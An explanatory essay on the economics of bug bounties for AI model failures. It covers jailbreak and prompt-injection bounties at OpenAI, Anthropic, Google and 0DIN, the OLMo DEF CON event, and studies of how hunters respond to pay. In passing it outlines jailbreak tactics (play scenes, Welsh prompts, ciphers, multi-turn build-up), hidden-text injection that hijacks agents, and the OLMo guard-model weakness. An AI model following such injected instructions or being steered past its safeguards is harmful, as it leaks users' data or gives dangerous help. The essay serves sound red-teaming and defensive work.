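# What bug bounty economics says about paying people or machines to find AI model failures

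## How bug bounties work and what AI developers want them to find

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in a product. Normally, only the first person to report a flaw is paid. The people who search for flaws, called hunters, are not employees and are not paid for their time. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s, and some AI developers now offer them for failures in how their models behave. These developers could instead spend the money on hired testers or on software that attacks the model automatically. Researchers have measured a good deal about how bounties perform, but mostly for ordinary software flaws, so applying their results to AI models requires justification.

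The name "bug bounty" goes back to Netscape, maker of one of the first popular web browsers, which announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test versions of Navigator 2.0 in October 1995. Newsbytes, in *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), reported that the first person to report a severe security bug would get $1,000, and the first to report a lesser one would get merchandise. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, puts the initial budget at $50,000 and adds that Netscape required secrecy about the flaws it paid for, after some bad publicity over holes that outsiders had posted to a mailing list. The idea spread slowly: Mozilla (2004) offered $500 for each critical security bug in its open-source software, Google followed in 2010 and Facebook in 2011. Smaller firms joined in large numbers only after the online platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd began to host programmes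 for them. Wachs cites HackerOne's count that firms paid hunters over $36 million in 2021.

### From submission to payment

GitLab, which makes software for storing and managing code, publishes its security staff's instructions for handling bug reports in *HackerOne Process*. A hunter submits the flaw through HackerOne, with steps to reproduce it. HackerOne's staff then triage the report, checking its validity, novelty and severity before anyone decides on payment. Once they confirm the flaw, a GitLab engineer takes over. The engineer usually trusts HackerOne's check but may repeat it when the impact is unclear. In that case, the engineer writes a new attack because the hunter's code could be malicious.

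Then the engineer looks for duplicates, which are valid reports of flaws that the company already knows about or that someone reported earlier. The engineer searches both previous HackerOne reports and GitLab's own list of issues, so a hunter can lose the reward because an employee found the same flaw first. Hunters can't see confidential issues, and Wachs notes that they waste significant effort on flaws that companies know about but haven't fixed.

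Two reports usually count as duplicates if one repair would fix both, even if they look quite different. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* describes a hunter who files 50 reports, one for each page of a website that lacks protection against forged requests, in which another site makes a logged-in visitor's browser submit something on the visitor's behalf. If the site has no such protection anywhere and the owner can switch it on everywhere with a single change, Bugcrowd rewards the first report and marks the other 49 as duplicates. If 45 pages had the protection and only five lacked it, the owner would owe five rewards.

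When a report is valid and original, a GitLab engineer scores the flaw's severity using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula that gives a number from 0 to 10 based on facts such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet and whether a victim has to click something. The score determines the bounty. One colleague has to approve the award if the score is low or medium, and two if it is high or critical. Google leaves more to its reviewers' judgement. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's programmes, reports that the company publishes only the maximum reward for each type of flaw, and that reviewers then apply bonuses or penalties, for example for the quality of the report.

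GitLab pays part of the bounty at triage, except for low-severity flaws, and the rest when it ships a fix. If 30 days pass without a fix, it may pay the approved sum anyway. It makes the issue public 90 days after the patch.

Many reports never get this far. An invalid report describes no real or eligible flaw, and the platforms use points to discourage such reports. HackerOne's *Report States* says a hunter gains seven reputation points for a report that ends in a fix, loses five for one with no reproducible problem, and loses ten for spam. Hunters care about the points because employers look at them. Bugcrowd, the other large platform, gives 40 points for the first report of a critical flaw and 10 for a duplicate, according to its *Earning Cash Rewards*, but only the first reporter gets cash. That rule limits the company to one payment per flaw, gives hunters a reason to report at once,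 and stops them from collecting twice by having a friend report the same flaw. Wang and colleagues found that most reports at Google lead to no bug for a product team to fix.

### Public and private programmes

A public programme accepts reports from anyone, while a private one accepts them only from hunters the organisation has invited. All programmes on HackerOne start as private. HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs* recommends going public only after an organisation has invited more than 100 hunters, received ten reports and shown that it can answer them promptly, because the volume of reports can then grow five- to tenfold. Some companies see no need to go public, and most bounties at Cisco, the network equipment maker, are private. Inviting hunters also lets a company choose people it trusts, which matters more when the finding itself is dangerous, such as a reliable way to get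 weapons advice out of a model.

Without bug bounty platforms, a hunter who reported a flaw could not easily tell whether a company was being honest when it claimed to know about the flaw already, and a company could not tell a capable stranger from a time-waster. Wachs argues that HackerOne made the market workable by publishing track records for both sides, standardising reports, and moderating disputes.

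### What AI developers are looking for

AI companies run software with ordinary flaws. A bug that let one ChatGPT user read another's conversations, for example, would belong in a conventional security bounty. A model failure is behaviour by an AI model that its developer meant to prevent and that someone can trigger or observe. It can happen without any programming error, as when the code runs as intended but the model gives an answer that its developer trained it to withhold. People look for such failures by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the problem.

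A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was built to refuse. For example, a user might get insults out of a chatbot trained not to insult people by asking for the lines of a rude character in a play. This jailbreak is trivial, and OpenAI (2026) names rude language as an example of what its public safety bounty does not pay for. A universal jailbreak is one reusable jailbreak that works on most or all of a set of forbidden requests. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), hunters had to find one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of a set of biological and chemical safety questions.

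Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, to make it act against its user. In a harmless case, a recipe page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI agent to recommend a certain brand of flour. If someone asks for a summary of the page and gets an advertisement for the flour, the injection has worked. In a serious case, the hidden text makes the agent send the user's private data to a stranger.

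Red teaming can also be done by automated search, in which software, usually another AI model, generates and refines the attempts. With the polite chatbot, an attacking model might write a hundred different requests for an insult. A scoring program then picks out the replies that came closest, and the attacking model rewrites the requests that produced them and tries again.

AI developers at first excluded model failures from their bounties. OpenAI (2023) opened a programme on Bugcrowd that April, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 for security flaws. Its rules excluded jailbreaks, and TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the explanation that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The objection has some merit, because Bugcrowd's test for duplicates assumes that it is clear what a fix covers, and a developer who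 retrains a model against one jailbreak may or may not have stopped similar ones. Severity is also hard to assess. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened a HackerOne programme in July 2026 for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, it noted that no agreed framework existed for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

Developers have avoided part of this difficulty by paying for a narrower set of findings. In the summer of 2024 Anthropic offered invited hunters up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and in May 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI (2026) made its biological programme permanent in July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000. These offers are separate from the companies' security bounties, which keep the old exclusion. For example, the security rules Anthropic posted in May 2026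 still put jailbreaks out of scope.

### Paying by result, by the hour or by computing

A bounty pays only for results. A developer can instead pay testers or outside security auditors by the hour, or pay for computing to run an automated search. All three methods can find the same failure, but when a search finds nothing, the searcher bears the loss under a bounty and the developer bears it under the other two.

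With a bounty, the hunter bears the risk of working for nothing. Wang and colleagues describe a labour market in which hunters have no contract, explicit or implicit, for their time, and pay depends a good deal on luck as well as effort, because nobody knows in advance whether a bug exists or how long it will take to find. A hunter who finds a real flaw can still go unpaid if someone else reports it first. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, told TechTarget in 2023 that the best researchers will not sign nondisclosure agreements when the pay is not guaranteed. The developer has costs too, because someone has to read the worthless reports.

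A developer bears the loss when hired testers or automated searches find nothing, because it pays for the testers' week or for every run regardless. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give figures for an automated search, though for software flaws and not model failures. They ran Anthropic's model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but that understates the cost of finding it, because they could not have known beforehand which run would find it. The total overstates the cost, since the other runs produced several dozen further findings.

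Suppose, to take invented figures, that ten people each spend 40 hours trying to jailbreak a model. If they are hunters after a $10,000 bounty and none succeeds, the developer pays no reward and the hunters have worked 400 hours for nothing. If they are testers hired at $100 an hour, the developer pays $40,000 and gets no jailbreak, although it can ask for a record of everything they tried, which unsuccessful hunters rarely supply. If one person succeeds, the bounty costs $10,000 and the other nine hunters earn nothing, while the testers still cost $40,000. The bounty costs the developer less in both cases, but hunters who expect to go unpaid will work elsewhere unless the reward makes up for the risk.

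Contests are another way to pay by result. In October 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan relaunched its red teaming contest, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A prize fund caps what the organisers spend on rewards, but entrants may still win nothing.

However a developer pays, people or machines may do the searching, and hunters now use AI tools. Wang and colleagues ended their main study period in December 2024 partly because such tools became popular for bug reports in 2025 and would have distorted the results. Anthropic does not ban the tools in its security rules, but it asks hunters to validate their reports and include a working demonstration, and it may close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. OpenAI's engineers use the company's models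 to find and reproduce flaws in its software, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The company also plans an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

A developer who offers a bounty may be paying for machine work, while the hunter pays for the computing, including the failed runs. Bounty figures from before 2025 mostly describe people working without much help from AI, so a developer who uses them to budget in late 2026 is assuming that hunters with better tools will respond to money in roughly the same way.

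## Deciding which model failures earn a reward

A developer has to decide what counts as one finding before it can set a price. This is usually straightforward with ordinary software. For example, a website either shows one customer another customer's orders or it doesn't. An engineer can follow the steps in the report to reproduce the problem, and the same steps no longer work after the repair.

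Model failures are harder to define than software bugs. Retraining a model against one jailbreak may leave similar ones working. A model's output is also partly random, so the same prompt may get a refusal nine times and forbidden instructions the tenth. And because people can phrase a request in endless ways, two hunters may submit prompts that share no words but exploit the same weakness.

Some failures don't involve an attack. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) gives the example of lawyers who filed court briefs citing cases that a language model had made up, which harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts. The made-up cases may have been the expected result of a known error rate, which a developer would be unlikely to pay to hear about again, or they may have been a sign of a deeper problem.

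### Fifty prompts, four techniques or one cause

Suppose a hunter sends in 50 prompts that get a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, which its developer trained it to refuse. Twenty prompts ask for the explanation as a scene in a play, 15 ask in Welsh for an answer in English, ten put the request in a cipher, and five build up to it over several messages. The developer finds that it filters users' questions but not the model's answers. All 50 prompts disguise only the question, so one filter on the answers would stop them all. At $500 per finding, the developer would owe $25,000 if it pays for each prompt, $2,000 if it pays for each of the four techniques, and $500 if it pays for the single cause.

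Paying per prompt is the easiest scheme to administer, because whoever does triage only has to run the prompt and read the reply. But once a hunter has a trick that works, producing more prompts that use it takes almost no effort, especially if an AI model writes them, so the developer pays many times for the same information.

A technique is closer to what the developer wants to learn. Mozilla's 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN, which buys flaws in other companies' models, names most of its public disclosures after a tactic, such as "Plagiarism Detection" or "Dialect Transition", and most of these tactics worked on several models. But it is hard to decide where one technique stops and another starts. Requests in Welsh and Breton presumably use the same technique, but a hunter could argue either way about whether requests in Welsh and in a cipher do, and $500 depends on the answer.

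Paying per cause follows the usual test for duplicates in ordinary software. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, gives one reward for all the flaws that come from a single underlying issue. In May 2026 Anthropic told hunters that it was working on a broader fix for ways around the permission box that Claude Code, its programming tool, shows before running a command. It said it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix covered them. Anthropic could announce this because its engineers already knew roughly what was wrong. With a model, the developer may not know the cause for months, or there may be several causes, and a hunter working from outside can't see any of them. The lock-picking hunter would get $500 for four tricks and couldn't have predicted that amount.

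### The OLMo bounty

Most of these problems arose within two days at a bounty in August 2024. The Allen Institute for AI invited visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas to find flaws in OLMo, its open language model. McGregor and colleagues, who helped run and judge the event, say that 495 people prepared 200 reports and that the judges paid $7,400 from a $10,000 fund.

The organisers wrote a model card, a document setting out what OLMo was for and how well it performed, as a standard for judging reports. They made its claims too ambitious so that there would be plenty to find. A report had to show, with supporting evidence, that OLMo's behaviour contradicted the card and that the contradiction mattered.

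Most hunters looked for a way past OLMo's safeguards, as they would with any other computer system. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a hunter had demonstrated a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. A single bad reply might be due to chance. To keep people interested, the judges introduced rewards during the first day of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. So many single-prompt jailbreaks came in that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day.

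One participant, a security engineer, disliked having his single prompts rejected, and then the new rule against single jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he gathered more systematic evidence and won two $500 awards, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have continued without both the early $50 payments and the later, higher standard. They recommend paying mainly for systematic failures while giving some limited recognition to single examples. That seems sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Most of it comes from one man whom the judges coached in person, whereas an online programme would have to coach people in writing.

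While reading reports, the judges also discovered that many of them shared a cause. OLMo had a separate guard model, called WildGuard, to catch harmful requests. When WildGuard caught one, the system sent it to OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than refusing outright. This left OLMo more open to jailbreaks than the organisers had expected. The hunters couldn't see this setting. If the judges had paid strictly per cause, many of the reports would have shared one award.

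Another participant, who had a background in policy research, noticed that the card seemed to offer OLMo for legal advice. He showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and that some of it was wrong or made up. In response, the organisers changed the card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice. This helps people who read model cards, but it didn't change how OLMo behaved. A developer that defines flaws by its own documentation can always remove one by editing the documentation, so hunters have good reason to want the definitions fixed before they start. Anthropic's security bounty pays only $100, at the company's discretion, for a report that leads to nothing more than a warning in the documentation.

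### What developers pay for now

OpenAI's programme for biological jailbreaks avoids many of these arguments by using a fixed test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a hunter to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first to succeed would get $25,000 (now $50,000). The permanent programme that followed is also private. After 27 July 2026 only GPT-5.6 was in scope, and OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about later changes.

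Even with a fixed test, a company must decide what to pay for partial success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that cleared all ten of its questions and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. OpenAI was in effect offering $15,000 extra for a jailbreak that an attacker could reuse without adapting it. The 2026 terms drop the second prize and leave smaller awards for partial wins to OpenAI's discretion.

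Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test of filters meant to block information about weapons, in which hunters had a list of ten forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. This requirement disappointed the software developer Simon Willison, because a prompt that worked on some of the questions would also have shown a worrying gap. When Anthropic opened a version with eight questions to the public in February 2025, it also paid for less than a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams shared $55,000. One had a universal jailbreak, one had a "borderline-universal" one, and two had used several separate jailbreaks.

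Anthropic's own definition also varies. In a document about its safeguards, Anthropic describes highly effective universal jailbreaks as those that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. A prompt that worked on six questions out of ten would meet that description but fail the ten-question test.

By mid-2026 Anthropic's private bounty programme was offering up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that worked on a set list of harmful biological questions. This figure comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's public security bounty excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, although the company asks people to email it about safety problems they find.

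The public programmes at OpenAI and Google pay mostly for reports of attacks that cause harm, and seldom for reports of forbidden text. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, covers hidden text that hijacks a user's agent, agents that do something harmful on their own, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways for a user to get around a ban. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix. SecurityWeek gives the maximum reward as $7,500, while Pogorelec reported that OpenAI's security bounty now has a base reward of up to $100,000 for exceptional flaws.

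Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, although Google encourages people to report them anyway. The programme does pay when a prompt injection makes a product take a harmful action or leak a user's data. For example, hidden text that made Google's assistant send out someone's emails might earn thousands of dollars, while a hidden advertisement for flour would earn nothing.

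Both companies also exclude harm that people could easily do without the model. OpenAI won't pay for a jailbreak that produces information anyone could find with a search engine. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate the new programme, excluded answers to harmful questions if the answers were already online. The rule saves money, but triagers also have to check whether the information is already available.

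0DIN buys jailbreaks in their own right. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, $5,000 for planting harmful or misleading material in the data a model uses or produces, and $15,000 for extracting a closed model's internal parameters. It won't pay for jailbreaks about illicit substances on Claude and several other models, or about copyright on a few. It also lists $100 for extracting a model's hidden instructions, but marks this reward as not applicable for all the models on the list. A flaw must be new, unpublished and present in the latest generation of models.

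0DIN covers some models whose developers had no bounty of their own for universal jailbreaks. In a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, the Future of Life Institute found no such bounty at xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. xAI's Grok models are on 0DIN's list.

Under the 0DIN terms of October 2026, a hunter can first send in a short summary of a flaw, and 0DIN will reply within three business days with a decision on whether it is in scope and a likely price range. Hunters can therefore find out whether a flaw is eligible before writing a full report, though the process doesn't protect them from a rival who reports first. Other developers could copy it at little expense.

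### How often a failure has to happen

OpenAI's safety bounty pays for a prompt injection only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Suppose an instruction hidden in a web page hijacks an agent in one conversation out of 1,000. That rate is far below the threshold, but if a million agents read the page, the attacker can steal data from about 1,000 users, and probably doesn't care which ones.

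Someone whose jailbreak fails can try it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000, this chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts and 90% after 2,302. A script could make that many attempts in an afternoon, unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls the 50% threshold far too high because a terrorist group would need only one success to get help with a weapon. The essay somewhat overstates the rule by applying it to every report, since OpenAI's announcement applies the 50% figure only to prompt injection and data theft. The essay itself also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the hunter can show that the result was not a fluke.

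There is a good case for strict thresholds, though, which is that rare failures are expensive to check.

| How often the attack works | Successes in a million attempts | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 5 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

When a failure occurs in 50% of runs, an engineer can confirm the report in a few minutes. If the rate is 0.1%, someone has to pay for about 3,000 runs and find the bad reply among them, then repeat the process after the repair to be reasonably sure it worked.

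Low thresholds also reward luck. If a model gives a forbidden answer to one request in 1,000 whatever the wording, a hunter who sends 10,000 requests will get about ten forbidden answers without finding any particular weakness. The hunter could report each one as a finding and leave out the other 9,990 replies. At the OLMo event, the software recorded every prompt and reply, so the judges could see whether someone had reported only the failures.

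A developer could use the same idea to pay for rare failures without paying for all the checking. It could ask the hunter for a complete log of attempts. Ten successes in 10,000 attempts would put the true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%, with 95% confidence. The developer could then estimate how often the failure would happen in normal use and how much harm each case would do. A thousand rude replies in a million conversations might not justify a reward, but a thousand leaked mailboxes would. The required success rate should therefore be lower for more harmful failures. OpenAI's rule about high-impact exploits is already a step in this direction, although it doesn't specify a success rate.

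When a jailbreak has to clear every question in a fixed set, the number of questions determines how reliable it must be. A jailbreak that works half the time on each question, independently, will clear five questions in about 3% of complete runs and ten questions in about 0.1%. Cutting the list from ten questions to five therefore made the test much easier for an unreliable jailbreak to pass. OpenAI's published terms don't limit the number of attempts, so a patient hunter might still win with one.

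### Secrecy and narrow scope

The essay's other main complaint is that outsiders can't see which reports a developer accepts or rejects, or why. OpenAI had rewarded only six reports in its safety programme when the essay appeared, and the essay's author couldn't tell whether the cause was strong safeguards, too few hunters or overly strict judging. The essay asks developers to publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons for each decision. After the OLMo event, where many participants struggled to understand what made a report acceptable, McGregor and colleagues similarly suggested a public list of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones too.

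Publishing a biological jailbreak prompt that works would give it to everyone. But the nondisclosure agreement for OpenAI's programme goes further than that danger requires, because it covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. A developer could publish the general type of attack, its decision and the amount paid without revealing the prompt. 0DIN publishes the details of a model flaw only once it decides that the flaw no longer has much effect on mainstream models.

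The essay also criticises the limits on who can enter and what they can test. At the time, OpenAI's biological programme covered only GPT-5.5 in one desktop product, lasted about three months and took only applicants with relevant experience. OpenAI has since removed the end date but still selects applicants and makes them sign the agreement. The essay suggests letting newcomers show their skills in a test environment with nothing sensitive in it, possibly with an AI model grading their attempts.

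It is harder to agree with the essay's proposal that almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm should be eligible for a reward, because somebody has to judge the reports. The OLMo judges had to work out whether a chemical formula was for something dangerous or illegal, and they consulted legal experts about other reports. Some of the model's answers were harmful only if the user meant harm, and some were taboo in one country but celebrated in another. If an organisation can't judge reports about a particular use of its model, McGregor and colleagues advise it to consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it.

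## Forecasting who will take part and how much they will find

Before opening a bounty, a developer needs a rough forecast of how many flaws hunters will report, and when. AI developers have published too little about their own programmes to support such a forecast, so the best evidence comes from ordinary software. *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) covers 35 public programmes on HackerOne, from the platform's launch in December 2013 to February 2016. The sample includes every public programme that disclosed details of its rewards, but excludes the 45 that didn't and all private programmes.

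### How findings fall off after launch

Most of the busiest programmes had a burst of findings within weeks of opening and then a long decline. Maillart and colleagues measured the decline by putting the programmes' counts of paid findings on a common scale and taking the median at each age. The rate fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a typical programme's rate of new findings drops by about 24% each time its age doubles. In the tenth week, the rate is about 40% of what it was in the first.

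If the rate of findings falls as t^−0.4, total findings grow as t^0.6, so doubling the duration multiplies the total by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. For example, a programme with 100 findings in its first year would get about 23 of them in the first month, then 52 more in the second year and 42 in the third. The third-year figure is an extrapolation, because HackerOne was barely two years old when the data ended.

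Individual programmes can differ greatly from this curve. Twitter received findings at an almost constant rate, while findings at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

Two later studies differ somewhat on the decline. Walshe and Simpson (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, concluded from charts of six programmes that the rate stays fairly constant after the first spike. This conflicts only partly with a t^−0.4 decline, in which the rate falls 60% between weeks one and ten but only 24% between weeks 50 and 100, a drop that would be hard to see on a chart of running totals. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, had more data and found a substantial decline. They estimated that a programme at the 75th percentile of age would get 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, when the median programme got four.

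The decline probably happens because the easy flaws run out and hunters leave for other programmes. A developer would respond differently to each cause, but the counts can't separate them.

### How much a bigger crowd helps

Across the 35 programmes, total findings rose as h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so programmes with twice as many hunters tended to have about 2.1 times as many findings. Since doubling the duration gives only 1.5 times as many, a developer might conclude that it should spend on recruiting people rather than keeping the programme open. Maillart and colleagues recommend something similar. They suggest putting effort into attracting newcomers, even at the expense of retaining hunters who have already done well.

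The 2.1 figure is a correlation between programmes, though, and no one tested the effect of doubling the number of hunters. A company with a large, flawed website will attract more hunters and also have more flaws to find. A programme that has been open longer will have accumulated more of both.

The study also apparently counted only hunters who had found something, because its data were records of rewards. Findings would therefore tend to rise with the number of hunters counted, whatever effect recruitment had. A developer that invites 100 more people will get some who find nothing and some who report flaws that others have already reported. It should expect fewer findings than the formula suggests, but it can't work out how many fewer from this study.

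Some hunters found far more flaws in a programme than others. The share of hunters with more than x findings fell as x^−1.63, so about a third as many people passed 20 findings as passed ten. Findings per hunter also had an upper limit, which the article puts at about 40 in one passage and 400 in another. The authors attribute this to each person's particular skills and habits of thought, which expose certain flaws and then stop turning up new ones.

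Other data show the same concentration. Walshe and Simpson found that HackerOne's top 100 users had submitted 40,690 of its nearly 72,000 reports, and that the top five had submitted almost 10%. In the Google programme that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, 487 people found 957 flaws in two years, about two each. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" hunters, who come across a flaw while using a product, and that a smaller group of professionals treats the work as a major source of income.

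This makes small private programmes hard to forecast. A group of thousands of hunters almost certainly includes a few prolific ones, but when a programme invites 20, the result may depend on whether one particular person accepts.

### Why hunters move on

Maillart and colleagues also estimated what a hunter gains by staying in one programme. A hunter's total earnings there after k findings grew as k^1.40, faster than in proportion to k, because later findings paid more on average. But the frequency of kth findings fell as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45.

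For example, a hunter with ten findings had earned about 25 times as much as a hunter with one, but tenth findings were only about one-seventieth as common as first findings. The expected payoff at the tenth finding was therefore about 35% of the payoff at the first. When each hunter's findings were counted across all the programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly, as k^0.19, reaching about one and a half times its initial value at the tenth finding. On these figures, hunters do better by spreading their effort across programmes than by looking for more findings in one.

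The calculation leaves out the time hunters spend searching, for which there were no data. It may also be partly circular. The authors argue that hunters move to other programmes because their expected payoff falls, but some of that fall could be a result of the moves. The records don't distinguish someone who found two flaws and left because a better programme had opened from someone who found two and then tried for weeks without finding a third.

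It is also unclear how much new programmes take from old ones. In the simplest of four regressions by Maillart and colleagues, each extra programme that opened on HackerOne in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng objected that companies may have joined because existing programmes were getting plenty of reports. But that would make the regression understate any loss of reports, so it can't explain the drop.

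Their own test isolated the new programmes that followed publicly reported data breaches, because these breaches give companies a reason to join that has little to do with HackerOne's performance. They found a small loss that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the difference may be because their sample included private programmes, which have a steadier group of hunters.

Hunters also became more loyal as the market matured. Wachs found that hunters who filed at least two reports in a year sent an average of between two and three to each firm they reported to in HackerOne's early years, and nearly four by 2020 and 2021. He suggests that hunters settle on firms they have found worth working with, and that newcomers use the published track records to find suitable firms faster.

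### What programmes cost and how hunters respond to pay

Walshe and Simpson collected public data on 212 HackerOne programmes and 99 Bugcrowd programmes in December 2018 and January 2019. They divided each HackerOne programme's total spending by the number of days since its launch. The average was $230 a day (95% confidence interval $126 to $334), or about $84,000 a year. An average programme received 156 valid reports a year, so each report cost roughly $540.

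Some programmes cost far more than this. Oath, which then owned Yahoo, spent almost $1 million a year. Postmates, a delivery company, spent $26,124 on 75 flaws within a week of launch.

Walshe and Simpson also looked at the severity of the 3,000 reports that HackerOne programmes had most recently disclosed:

| Severity | Share of disclosed reports | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8.5% | $7,924 |
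| High | 19.6% | $2,610 |
| Medium | 33.5% | $786 |
| Low | 28.8% | $225 |
| None | 9.6% | $0 |

They apply these shares to the 156 reports and tell companies to expect 13 critical flaws a year. But 13 critical flaws at $7,924 each would cost about $103,000, which is more than the average programme spends in total. Disclosed reports are probably more serious, or better paid, than the rest. The table shows how steeply payments rise with severity, but it isn't a reliable way to predict how many critical reports will arrive.

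The $84,000 also understates the full cost because, as Sridhar and Ng point out, it leaves out platform subscriptions, programme management and the staff time spent sifting reports.

Both studies found that paying more brings in only slightly more reports. When Walshe and Simpson compared programmes, differences in the average bounty accounted for about 5% of the variation in the number of reports. This is a crude test, because companies whose flaws are hard to find may have to pay more to get any reports.

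Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's own data on public and private programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. They analysed over 3,800 monthly observations of programmes that had together received more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated how the number of valid reports changed with the bounty, allowing for the programme's age, how quickly the company fixed flaws, and lasting differences between programmes. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in bounty, was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme, so doubling the bounty would bring 7% to 15% more valid reports. For a programme that gets four a month, that is about one extra report every two or three months.

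In this estimate, a trivial flaw counts as much as a disastrous one. If higher pay led hunters to look for one serious flaw instead of ten minor ones, the count would fall even though the company became safer. Sridhar and Ng had no data on severity, so they think they probably underestimated the response to higher pay. Wang and colleagues separated flaws by value after Google's 2024 reward increase and found a much stronger response for the most valuable ones.

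A company's size and fame made little difference to how many valid reports it received. A company at the 75th percentile for Twitter followers got only 0.09 more valid reports a month than one at the 25th. This suggests that a well-known AI developer shouldn't expect its fame to bring in many more findings. The regression left about 60% of the variation unexplained, even after allowing for fixed differences between programmes, so any forecast for a single programme should have a wide margin of error.

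HackerOne funded the study. Ng worked there at the time, and Sridhar had worked there earlier. The company can sell bounty programmes to small firms more easily if hunters don't need much money. The authors say they were free to report their results as long as they didn't identify companies or hackers. They did publish the decline with age, which is unwelcome to a company that depends on renewals. But the data are private, so outsiders can't check the elasticity estimate.

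### What hunters want and what they earn

Sridhar and Ng infer from the low elasticity that hunters are largely motivated by things other than money. Hunters themselves say otherwise in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. They turned the ratings into weights. The estimated chance that a hunter would rank one factor above another is the first factor's weight divided by the sum of the two weights.

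Among the benefits of bounty work, money had the highest weight, at 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Reputation had a weight of only 0.048. By these weights, a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only about 53% of the time.

Hunters can care about money and still respond weakly to a higher bounty. They may already be finding all the flaws they can, or they may care more about their chance of earning anything than about the advertised reward. One interviewee preferred a programme without "really huge payouts" because hunters who know a programme well submit more to it. When hunters chose between programmes, scope (which products and kinds of flaw are eligible) had more weight than the reward (0.156 versus 0.120). Most interviewees wanted a wide scope because it gave them more places to look. A bounty for one model and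 five fixed questions offers very few, so it may need a large reward to compensate.

The age of a programme had a weight of only 0.023, which fits poorly with the idea that hunters chase new launches. The interviews support that idea more, since 12 people preferred newer programmes and six preferred older ones. Those who preferred older programmes mentioned managers with more experience handling reports and more public information to learn from.

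The worst obstacles were slow or missing replies, at 0.130, and disappointing decisions, such as a lowered severity rating, at 0.120. A developer can reduce both without raising rewards, although it may need more staff.

Most hunters earn little from bounties. Of the 115 people in the rating survey who gave their yearly bounty income, 33 made less than $1,000 and another 57 made less than $30,000. Only 12 made $75,000 or more. More than half of the hunters surveyed spent under ten hours a week on bounties. Income is probably more unequal among all hunters than in the survey, because Akgul and colleagues found most respondents through published bug reports and so missed people who had searched without success.

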